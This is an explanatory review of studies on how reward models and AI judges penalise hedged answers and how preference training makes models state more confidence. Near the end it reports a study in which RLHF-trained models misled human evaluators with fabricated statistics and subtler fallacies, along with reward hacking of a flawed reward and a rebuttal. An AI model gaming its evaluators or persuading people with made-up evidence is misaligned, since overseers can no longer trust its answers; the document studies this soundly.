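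This experiment can't show whether reward models favor certainty, penalize doubt, or both, because it compares high confidence ratings with low ones and never tests the same answer, under the same instruction, without a rating. The low ratings also express much more doubt than "I think", since a speaker who rates an answer 0 or 1 out of 10 is practically disowning it.

Leng and colleagues repeated the test on more reward models and found the same bias in all of them, to varying degrees. When they removed the instruction to state a confidence and left only the numbers, the bias weakened but persisted, so part of the effect depends on the instruction that explains what the numbers mean.

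It's not clear why the bias exists. Leng and colleagues point out that the usual training datasets rarely contain answers with explicit confidence ratings, so reward models are unlikely to have learned it from raters' choices between such answers. One guess is that reward models extended a penalty for verbal hedges to low confidence ratings. Another is that the underlying language model learned from ordinary text that things rated 9 out of 10 tend to be better than things rated 2.

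### The same answer with one hedge added

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether reward models penalize doubt. They used right and wrong answers to more than 27,000 multiple-choice questions and worded each answer in two ways, as "The answer is…" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". The questions came from PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K-MC (school maths) and a selection of reasoning tasks from BigBench.

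Three of the five reward models came from the company Skywork, which trained them the same way on top of different language models. One of these, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, DeBERTa, is the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested with opening phrases.

Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can do the task should score the plain right answer highest, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer. But all five models tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The table's two middle columns are simple averages of their results over the four question sets. The last column is their own figure for how far accuracy falls when the right answer is hedged. Accuracy here means how often the right answer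 outscores a plain wrong one.

| Reward model | Plain wrong answer beats hedged wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 66% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 95% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 87% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 95% | 46% | 27.1 |

Averaged over the five models, the right answer won about 66% of the time when it was stated plainly and 44% of the time, which is worse than chance, when it included one expression of doubt. The average fall was 22.6 percentage points (given as "22.6%" in the paper's text).

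A high leaderboard rank did not protect a model from a large drop in accuracy. Skywork-Llama-8B had the second-largest drop, and DeBERTa, by far the weakest model on RewardBench 2, had the smallest. DeBERTa's small drop makes it look more robust than it is, because its accuracy on plain answers was already only about 50% and had little room to fall.

The penalty also varied with the subject. Plain wrong answers scored higher than hedged wrong ones 92% of the time on average on the maths questions, compared with 74% on PlausibleQA. Perhaps hedging sounds stranger in arithmetic, where a speaker can usually work out the answer and check it. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set, only AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA favoured the hedged wrong answer, scoring it higher 63% of the time.

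A hedge can be a sign that an answer is wrong, so a reward model that can't determine whether the answer is right has some reason to penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues partly addressed this by separating the questions that each model ranked correctly from those where it scored a wrong answer above the right one. In the second group, hedging the right answer should raise its score, because the model had rated that answer below a wrong one. But the three Skywork models still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version in 79% to 100% of these cases, depending on the model and question set. AllenAI's model came closer to the ideal on PlausibleQA, where it favored the plain version 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and only 24% when it hadn't. On maths, it almost always favored the plain version in both groups.

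Fein and colleagues also ran a test similar to Leng and colleagues', but used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" because they had found that some reward models favor particular numbers. They attached each label to the right answer and recorded which version scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would favor "high" on questions whose answers it ranks correctly and a lower label on the others. The rank correlation between the favored label and the model's correctness ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B was also among the models that penalized the verbal hedge most, so a good result on one kind of confidence statement is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

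This is much better evidence of a penalty for doubt than the audit or the opening phrases, because the comparison with a plain statement holds the answer fixed. It doesn't test a strengthener, so it can't show whether these models also give a bonus for certainty. Its only hedge, "I'm not entirely sure", is fairly strong and expresses the kind of personal doubt that people marked down in the sports forecasts, where they accepted numerical probabilities. A reward model might treat "There's a 70% chance that the answer is…" differently.

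The hedge also makes the answer seven words longer, which could affect the scores because reward models have biases about length. In another experiment in the same paper, the four newer models did worse when the right answer to a maths problem was long, while DeBERTa did much better. Length could therefore have added to the newer models' penalties and hidden part of DeBERTa's. But the long answers in that experiment had about 300 extra words, so seven words probably had little effect.

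### Why the penalty looks so much larger than the tilt

Hedged texts lose only slightly more often than they win in the training data, yet reward models score hedged answers lower almost every time.

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing different models. Zhou and colleagues audited the datasets used to train DeBERTa, which had the mildest penalty of the five models. With complete answers, DeBERTa scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged one only 66% of the time, which would be very surprising if every hedge lowered the score by the 5.9 points that the opening phrases suggested. The four newer models were trained on other data, and the audit did not measure how often hedged answers lose there. Skywork describes its data as the product of "human-AI synergy", so if the AI models that helped curate it were biased against hedging, they could have passed that bias on.

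Counting wins also makes a small penalty look large. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so if hedging always lowers the score, the plain version wins 100% of the comparisons between otherwise identical answers, whether the penalty is 0.1 points or 10. The 95% figures for two of the Skywork models show that the penalty is consistent, but not that it is large.

The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the penalty's size, because a hedge can only change the winner if it lowers the right answer's score by more than that answer's lead. But a modest penalty could still reduce accuracy a lot if the leads are narrow. That would fit Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the smallest of the newer models, which ranked only about 59% of the plain pairs correctly and lost the most accuracy. It fits Skywork-Llama-8B less well, since that model ranked about 73% correctly and lost nearly as much.

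The remaining explanations are conjecture. The training data may contain too few hedges to estimate the penalty accurately. The figure of −0.41 assumes a large number of otherwise equal pairs. With only five such pairs, there is an 8% chance that the plain answer wins all of them, in which case the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, and no finite gap minimizes it. But chance should sometimes favor the hedged answer too, so it can't easily explain why all five models are biased in the same direction.

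It seems more likely that reward models penalize hedges because of the kinds of replies they appear in. In preference data, hedges may often appear in refusals, evasions and wrong answers, and a reward model could learn to treat any hedge as a sign of an unhelpful reply. The audit's average would hide this because it combines "it is possible" in a careful summary with "I'm not sure" at the start of a failed answer. Fein and colleagues removed nearly all of the penalty by deleting a single direction from each model's internal representation of the text. This is what we would expect if the models had learned one general signal for hedging, but it doesn't show where they learned it.

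The short answers in the experiment may also have made the penalty larger. In "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Nouakchott", the hedge takes up seven of the eleven words, so the reward model has little else to score. The same phrase in a page of careful explanation might lower the score much less.

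## How AI judges treat expressions of certainty and doubt

Many AI judges mark hedged answers down, including some that have the correct answer in the prompt, and the size of the penalty varies enormously between judges. Judges ought to handle hedging better than reward models do, since a developer can tell a judge to ignore tone and give it the correct answer before it grades. There doesn't seem to be a published test of how judges released in 2026 treat hedged answers.

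### Grading with the answer key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tests this most directly, with a benchmark called EMBER. In its question-answering part, the judge compares a reply from GPT-4 or New Bing with a reference answer and says only "Yes" or "No" to whether the reply is correct. The expressions of certainty and doubt in the replies came from lists of 20 strengtheners, which convey certainty, and 20 weakeners, which convey doubt. Common phrases appeared more often. The paper tested five judges from 2024, and the table gives the percentage of correct replies that each one accepted.

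| Judge | GPT-4 answers, plain | With a strengthener | Hedged | New Bing answers, plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 92.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 82.3 |

The GPT-4-turbo row differs from the paper's main table, which seems to have the columns for right and wrong answers swapped. In the main table, that judge accepts slightly more of GPT-4's right answers when they are hedged (88.5%, against 86.5% when plain), and the paper treats this as an exception to the general bias. An appendix gives the results separately for the two sets of questions, and those combine to 91.7% for plain answers and 88.5% for hedged ones, the same figures that the main table lists under wrong answers.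 If the columns are swapped, GPT-4-turbo had a mild bias against hedging, like the other judges.

The judges also rejected more wrong answers when the answers were hedged. GPT-4o's accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers rose from 82.1% to 88.6%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 46.8% to 87.2%. So hedging made the judges more likely to say "No", whether or not the answer was right.

No judge accepted more right answers when the answers included expressions of certainty. Most judges accepted plain answers most often, then answers that expressed certainty, then answers that expressed doubt.

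The researchers also report a *verdict switch rate*, the percentage of items on which adding a marker changes the judge's verdict. It includes changes in both directions, from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. When GPT-4o graded GPT-4's right answers, hedging turned 19.4% of its verdicts from correct to incorrect and 0.4% from incorrect to correct, for a switch rate of 19.8%. Accuracy fell by 19.0 points, the difference between the two percentages.

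The switch rate is most useful when changes in the two directions cancel out. In one comparison, where both answers to an instruction contained a hedge, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by only 1.9 points although 22.1% of its verdicts changed. But the rate also includes changes that would have happened even if the text had stayed the same. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent a slightly older version of GPT-4o the same prompts twice, and about 5% of its verdicts changed. A switch rate of two or three percent may therefore be mostly noise.

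These failures are harder to excuse because a judge with the reference answer "Nouakchott" in its prompt doesn't need to infer from a hedge whether a response is correct. EMBER's human annotators had the same references and were almost unaffected.

The drop may be excusable because some of the added phrases do more than hedge. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" made up 10.3% of the weakeners, "Seems unlikely" 6.7% and "I don't know" 4.4%. A strict judge could count a reply containing one of these as not giving the answer. A judge that rejected all of those replies and treated the rest as before would lose about 20 points, close to what GPT-4o lost.

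Strict reading is probably at most part of the explanation. The hedges in New Bing's answers came from the same list, yet GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on those answers. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-turbo also accepted most of the hedged answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B rejected. It's not clear why hedging did less damage to New Bing's answers, but they may have been longer, which would make the hedge a smaller part of what the judge read.

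### Right and wrong answers side by side

EMBER's second part has 823 instructions, each with a right answer and a subtly wrong one. The judge has to pick the right answer without a reference answer. The researchers gave each answer a strengthener, a weakener or no marker, which makes nine combinations, and showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

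This design can measure the penalty for doubt and the bonus for certainty separately. In the table below, the wrong answer is always plain, and only the wording of the right one changes.

| Judge | Accuracy, both plain | Change when the right answer is hedged | Change when it has a strengthener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | −30.2 points | −9.6 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | −16.5 | −5.2 |
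| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | −19.3 | −6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | −6.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | −5.0 | −2.4 |

All five judges penalized expressions of doubt and, to a lesser extent, expressions of certainty. The last column is negative for every judge, whereas a bonus for certainty would make it positive.

Judges may penalize strengtheners more for awkward English than for certainty. One right answer in the benchmark is "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which passed the researchers' check for naturalness but isn't something a person would write. Awkward wording could also explain some of the penalty for hedges. The gap between the last two columns is a rough estimate of how much of that penalty is specific to doubt, and it ranges from 2.6 points for GPT-4o to 20.6 for Llama-3-8B.

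GPT-4o did best in this pairwise test, although it had done badly when grading single answers with a reference. This may be because a judge comparing two answers only has to prefer a hedged right answer to a wrong one, whereas a judge answering a yes-or-no question can reject the hedged answer outright. A judge that tolerates hedging in one format may not tolerate it in another.

### When the stronger model loses

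In these pairs one answer is always wrong, so the judge can choose based on correctness. But developers often use judges to compare two models whose answers may both be acceptable or both bad. EMBER also tested this kind of comparison, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The judge preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo by 58.6% to 41.4%. With weakeners added to GPT-4o's answers, the judge preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's by 77.2% to 22.8%.

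GPT-4o's share dropped by 35.8 points, more than twice the 16.5-point drop when it chose between a hedged right answer and a plain wrong one. This fits the arithmetic of reward models, where even a modest penalty for hedging can decide the comparison when two answers are about equally good.

The reversal is an extreme case, because the researchers apparently hedged all of the stronger model's answers. A model that hedged only when warranted would lose fewer comparisons. The result also comes from a single judge. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o were much less sensitive to hedging than Llama-3-70B on the pairs with one wrong answer.

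### Assertiveness in longer answers

EMBER's phrases are easy to spot, and they often sit in answers of a single sentence. JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 biases, instead has a model rewrite whole answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges on it, including seven reward models. (They are a different group from the Zhou, Hwang and colleagues who studied opening phrases.)

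For assertiveness, the researchers started with 500 pairs of answers from a public collection of human preferences. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers in each pair, weakening or removing assertive wording in the better answer and adding it to the worse one, while keeping the content as close to the original as possible. A stronger Gemini model then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers dropped any pair where its choice did not match the original human preference, which left 351 pairs.

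Their measure, the *bias sensitivity rate* (BSR), is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting:

BSR = Σ 1[ŷ_orig = y and ŷ_bias ≠ y] / Σ 1[ŷ_orig = y]

Here y is the answer that people preferred, ŷ_orig is the judge's choice between the original answers, and ŷ_bias is its choice between the rewritten ones. The function 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, got 87.2% of the original pairs right, or about 306. Its BSR for assertiveness was 5.9%, so it switched to the other answer on about 18 of those 306 after the rewrite.

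| Kind of judge | BSR for assertiveness |
|---|---|
| General models with a judging prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5.9%, Kimi-K2 9.0%, o4-mini 10.3%, DeepSeek-R1 11.6%, Qwen3-8B 17.7%, Qwen2.5-7B 23.3%, GPT-3.5-turbo 35.3% |
| Models fine-tuned as judges | JudgeLM-7B 26.3%, Selene-8B 43.8%, Auto-J-13B 45.5%, Prometheus-7B 68.4% |
| Reward models | Skywork-V2-Llama 6.3%, Skywork-V2-Qwen 7.0%, four others 18.6–21.6%, GRM-Llama3-8B 28.1% |

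The lowest scores might not reflect any bias. Two people checked 16 of the rewritten assertiveness pairs and found one in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. If that rate held for the whole set, about 6% of the pairs would have the wrong label, which is enough to account for the scores of Claude and the two newer Skywork models, though one pair in 16 gives only a very rough estimate. BSR also counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. Over all 12 biases, Claude's verdicts changed that way 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so some of its changes were probably ordinary inconsistency. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a score of 68.4%.

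BSR can't separate a penalty for doubt from a bonus for certainty, because the rewriting changes both answers. A judge may switch to the worse answer because that answer now sounds more confident or because the better one now sounds less so. It's also unclear how much doubt the better answers express. Gemini could either weaken or remove their assertive wording, so some may be plain statements. The benchmark's illustration pairs "0.9 is greater than 0.11", which has no hedge, with "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9".

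If EMBER's judges followed their usual preference for plain statements over strengthened ones, they would have judged that example correctly. The high scores on JudgeBiasBench must therefore come either from hedging in the better answers or from something that a passage written assertively throughout has and an inserted "I am certain" lacks.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. The researchers took pairs of summaries that had the same content in slightly different words and rewrote only one in each pair to sound more assertive. Any shift towards the rewritten summary therefore reflects a preference for certainty. With an ordinary judging prompt, five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters shifted towards the assertive summary by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points.

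That bonus is modest, and the evidence for it is weaker than EMBER's evidence for a penalty. The measure counts any shift away from the assertive summary as zero, so it can't be negative, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The summaries were also equally good by design, so the judges had very little besides tone to base a preference on. Still, it makes sense that small judges would reward confident prose, which often reads better, but not stock phrases of certainty, which often read worse.

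### Which judges resist tone

The EMBER paper concludes that larger models are less sensitive to expressions of certainty and doubt. The results for the two Llama judges support this. When GPT-4's right answers were hedged, the 8B model's score fell by 47.2 points and the 70B model's by 3.0. GPT-4o doesn't fit the pattern, since its score fell by 19.0 points even though it was one of the most capable judges tested.

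Model size also made a difference in a test that did not involve judging. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, and then asked whether the statements were true. Larger models tended to be less swayed by them. Claims with weak wording ("might be") were less persuasive than most, so some of the penalty judges give tentative answers may come from a general tendency of language models to discount tentative claims.

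Zhou, Huang and colleagues also credit reasoning with reducing bias, because the three judges they describe as having advanced reasoning (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini) had low scores across many biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also reports that switching on a model's thinking mode made it more robust against every bias it tested, but it didn't test assertiveness. The evidence that reasoning reduces assertiveness bias is thin. Kimi-K2, which isn't one of the three, did slightly better on assertiveness than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

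Training a model specifically to judge doesn't seem to help, and may hurt. All four fine-tuned judges did worse on assertiveness than Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary small model prompted to judge. Accuracy is also a poor guide to BSR. Selene-8B got 80.1% of the original pairs right and Qwen3-8B got 75.5%, but Selene's BSR was more than twice as high.

Preference data may matter most for reward models. Skywork trained an older and a newer reward model on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, and used more and better-filtered data for the newer one. The BSR for assertiveness fell from 21.6% to 6.3%. The two models are fairly well matched for a comparison between finished models, though other parts of the training may also have changed.

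The newer Skywork models do surprisingly well, given that they appear to be the ones that lost so much accuracy when Fein and colleagues added one hedge to the right answer. The two results could both hold if these models penalize hedging but usually score the answers in JudgeBiasBench further apart, since those answers are longer and differ in more ways. Across all the biases that apply to reward models, the Llama version scored the better answer an average of 9.15 points higher before rewriting and 8.54 points higher after.

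### Telling the judge about tone

EMBER tested two prompt changes meant to make the judge less influenced by tone, both with Llama-3-70B. One was a warning: "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." The other was chain-of-thought prompting, which has the judge write out its reasoning along with the verdict. The table gives the judge's accuracy when the right answer is stated plainly and when it is hedged. When the judge compares a pair of answers, the wrong one is always stated plainly.

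| Prompt | GPT-4's right answers, with a reference | Pairs, no reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% → 91.8% (−3.0) | 88.5% → 72.0% (−16.5) |
| With the warning | 93.6% → 89.3% (−4.3) | 88.3% → 74.1% (−14.2) |
| With written reasoning | 93.6% → 80.0% (−13.6) | 94.8% → 87.1% (−7.7) |

The paper concludes that both changes improve robustness without solving the problem. This holds for pairs, where written reasoning cut the loss by more than half. But when the judge had a reference answer, both changes increased the loss on right answers, and written reasoning more than quadrupled it. One guess is that reasoning helps the judge find the error in a wrong answer, which is most of what judging a pair requires. When the answer matches the reference, there is no error to find, and a judge that has to write something may dwell on the reply's statement that it "cannot provide a definitive answer".

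The warning that the markers "may be deceiving" could also easily make a judge stricter with any answer that contains them, rather than making it ignore tone. EMBER didn't test a more explicit instruction, such as telling the judge to mark a reply correct if it contains the reference answer, however unsure the reply sounds.

Even an explicit instruction may not be enough. Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. Five language models from 2026 obeyed fairly well on order, but all five still turned against better answers that had been padded with extra text. (Padding can make an answer worse as well as longer, so this isn't pure disobedience.)

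Changing the order of the judge's steps looks more promising. Tapwal and colleagues compared their ordinary prompt with two alternatives. The first told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict. This made the bias worse, with shifts of about 8 to 14 points towards the assertive summary. The researchers suggest that judges give an assertive tone extra credit on criteria like fluency.

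In the second alternative, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion without giving a verdict, and supported them with quotations from the texts. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change, and added up the scores. The shift fell to between 0 and 2 points.

Much of that improvement may come from ties. When no summary had been altered, judges given the ordinary prompt almost never declared a tie, while judges using the notes did so on 82% to 94% of pairs. A tie is the right verdict on two summaries with the same content, and a judge that nearly always declares one has few chances to be swayed. But the experiment doesn't show whether such a judge would still pick the better summary when there is one.

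### The judges of 2026

The newest judges in these tests of hedging and assertiveness are from 2025, and most are older. Researchers have tested newer judges for other biases, with partly encouraging results.

Lukassen and colleagues ran the most recent of these studies in October 2026. Their judges included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they also tested two OpenAI models from an older study for comparison. The best-known bias of AI judges, a preference for answers in a particular position, had almost disappeared in the 2026 models, but the effect of emotional tone had not weakened. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the new judges were still likely to judge against it. Some of the rewrites probably made the answers less clear, so those judgments may sometimes have been justified.

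The same study covers eight *typed decision models*, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that gives a probability for each option and writes no text. Emotional tone affected all eight. The accuracy of a typical one fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. The probabilities also showed shifts too small to change a verdict. A developer who uses the probability as a training reward would pass those shifts on to the trained model.

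*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing confident wording. It studies judges that can run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent has completed a task. Before the judge started, the researchers gave it a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In about 70% of the overturned verdicts from the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note.

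In a variant where the judge had to list the types of error in a failed attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported more types with the note than without it, though the researchers had no answer key and some of the extra errors may have been real. The increase was largest when the note said that an error was "definitely" present, smaller for "likely" and smallest for "might". So at least one judge from 2026 gives more weight to a claim because it sounds certain, even when it can check the claim itself. The claim came from a supposed reviewer, though, and a judge could reasonably trust an expert's report more than the answer it has to grade.

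## What training on these scores does to a model's stated confidence

A biased score does the most damage when developers train a model on it, because training can turn a slight preference into a consistent pattern in the model's answers. In theory, a reward model that takes off 0.41 points for hedging can cut the odds of a hedged answer 58-fold. Models do state more confidence after training on preferences, but training that rewards only correct answers also makes them more confident, so it's unclear how much of their confident tone comes from the bias against hedging.

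### How a small penalty grows

For a prompt x, RLHF tries to maximize the average score minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. E is the average over answers from the model being trained. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those answers and measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model. β sets how strongly that drift is penalized.

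*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025), a paper on models that read images, derives the best solution step by step. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

−β E[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

The expression under π(y|x) isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one:

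π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is then β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So the best policy (set of answer probabilities) is π*, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when comparing two answers. A reward difference of Δr therefore multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δr/β). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes this in tracing how raters' biases could reach a trained model.

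For the raters who preferred the plain answer 60% of the time, the hedging reward was −0.41. With β at 0.1, the odds of hedging fall by a factor of exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so a model that used to hedge 20% of its answers would hedge about 0.4% of them. The table shows the reduction for other splits and values of β.

| How often the hedged answer loses | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
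| 52% | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 55% | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 60% | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 58-fold |
| 75% | 3-fold | 9-fold | 59,000-fold |

At β = 1, a model that initially hedges half the time ends up hedging 40% of the time, which is how often the raters chose the hedged answer. Any smaller β exaggerates their preference. If plain texts won 54.5% of comparisons in the public preference data, even that slight preference would cut the odds of hedging about sixfold at β = 0.1. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that the developers of the open model Tülu 3 used this value for preference training, so it is realistic.

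The factor of 58 assumes that every hedged answer scores exactly 0.41 points below an otherwise identical plain one, and that the starting model hedges all its answers at the same rate. It also assumes that the reward model's scores are used without rescaling. Halving all the scores before training has the same effect as doubling β.

Real training also falls short of the optimum because proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, only approximately optimizes this objective, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes. PPO learns from a limited sample of the model's answers, and developers stop it after a limited number of steps. As the model hedges less, fewer hedges appear in the sample, so training has fewer chances to suppress them further.

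Training in several rounds can have the opposite effect. If developers start each round from the result of the last, k rounds have the same optimum as one round with β/k, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Two full rounds at β = 0.1 would cut the odds of hedging by a factor of 58 × 58, or more than 3,000.

Training can increase hedging even when hedged answers score lower on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies models' tendency to agree with users, proves that the best policy shows a behavior more often than the starting model only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher for answers with that behavior than for answers without it. When β is small, that average depends mostly on the highest scores. Suppose β is 0.1 and all plain answers score 0, while one hedged answer in ten scores +1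 and the other nine score −1. The best policy then hedges far more than the starting model because it concentrates on the few hedged answers that score +1, which might be careful answers to questions with no settled answer.

### Models before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training, mostly using prompts that asked the model to say how certain it was along with its answer. They tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model (davinci), a version fine-tuned on example answers (text-davinci-002) and a version trained with RLHF (text-davinci-003). They also compared Meta's Llama 2 base models with the chat versions. The base and fine-tuned models produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF models produced more strengtheners.

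This looks like a bonus for certainty, but a penalty for doubt may explain it. A bonus would be surprising because the OpenAssistant reward model scored strengtheners below plain statements. It still scored them 2.7 points above weakeners, though, and a model that has to say how sure it is can't easily give a plain statement. If the reward models behind these GPT and Llama models had similar preferences, a penalty for doubt would have been enough to cause the switch.

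This wasn't a controlled comparison. OpenAI and Meta may have changed much more between versions than the use of human feedback, and the Llama 2 chat models had both fine-tuning on examples and RLHF. The pattern also had exceptions, such as the smallest Llama 2 model in the main survey of deployed models, which used more weakeners than strengtheners.

Leng and colleagues have much cleaner evidence. They first compared two pairs of public models, one before and after PPO and the other before and after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs. They asked each model to answer commonsense questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards.

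The researchers then ran this training on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On six datasets, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but increased calibration error, and the models' confidence ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models compared differ only in the reinforcement learning stage, so that stage must have caused the changes.

It's less clear that the reward model's preference for high confidence ratings was responsible. The prompts for ordinary PPO didn't ask the model to rate its confidence, so it must have had few chances to earn a reward by writing "Confidence: 9". It may have picked up a generally more confident manner from its other answers. When Leng and colleagues did ask for ratings during training, the model was better calibrated with a reward model they had corrected for this bias than with the original one. So the way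 the reward model scores ratings matters at least when the training answers include them.

Hosking and colleagues noticed that people rated Llama 2 13B Chat as more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality. Cohere's Command 52B was the most "humble" by the same measure. Llama 2 was trained with RLHF, while Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. It is weaker evidence than comparing one model before and after RLHF, because the two models come from different companies and differ in size and training data.

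*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On exam questions, the average calibration error of the models' answer probabilities rose from 0.06 in the base versions to 0.22 in the tuned ones. Most of the increase came from the tuning itself, and the rest came from the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns.

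Stated confidence also became less accurate. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the average calibration error rose from 0.39 to 0.61. Both figures are high partly because the models had to rate all four options, three of which were always wrong. The instruction-tuned models were also, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. This comparison is well matched but broad, because "instruction-tuned" covers every stage of training after the base model.

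### Wrong answers that people accept

Preference training could also make wrong answers harder for people to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, the model wrote programs, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each one, which they could run and test.

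For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate evaluators who mostly write simple tests. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

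| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the answers were barely more accurate. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF and spent slightly more time on the programs after it, so they hadn't become lazier.

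The wrong answers were more persuasive mainly because their arguments were better, or at least looked better. They were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler, and the made-up evidence was more convincing. In one example, the model began with "I think" both before and after training. Fabricated statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing convinced the evaluator. The experiment is therefore about persuasion in general and doesn't show that hedges disappeared.

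Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs that they say made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward). They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

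The numbers in the table show that a model trained on a badly flawed reward can lead human evaluators to accept more wrong answers, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

### Other reasons for confident mistakes

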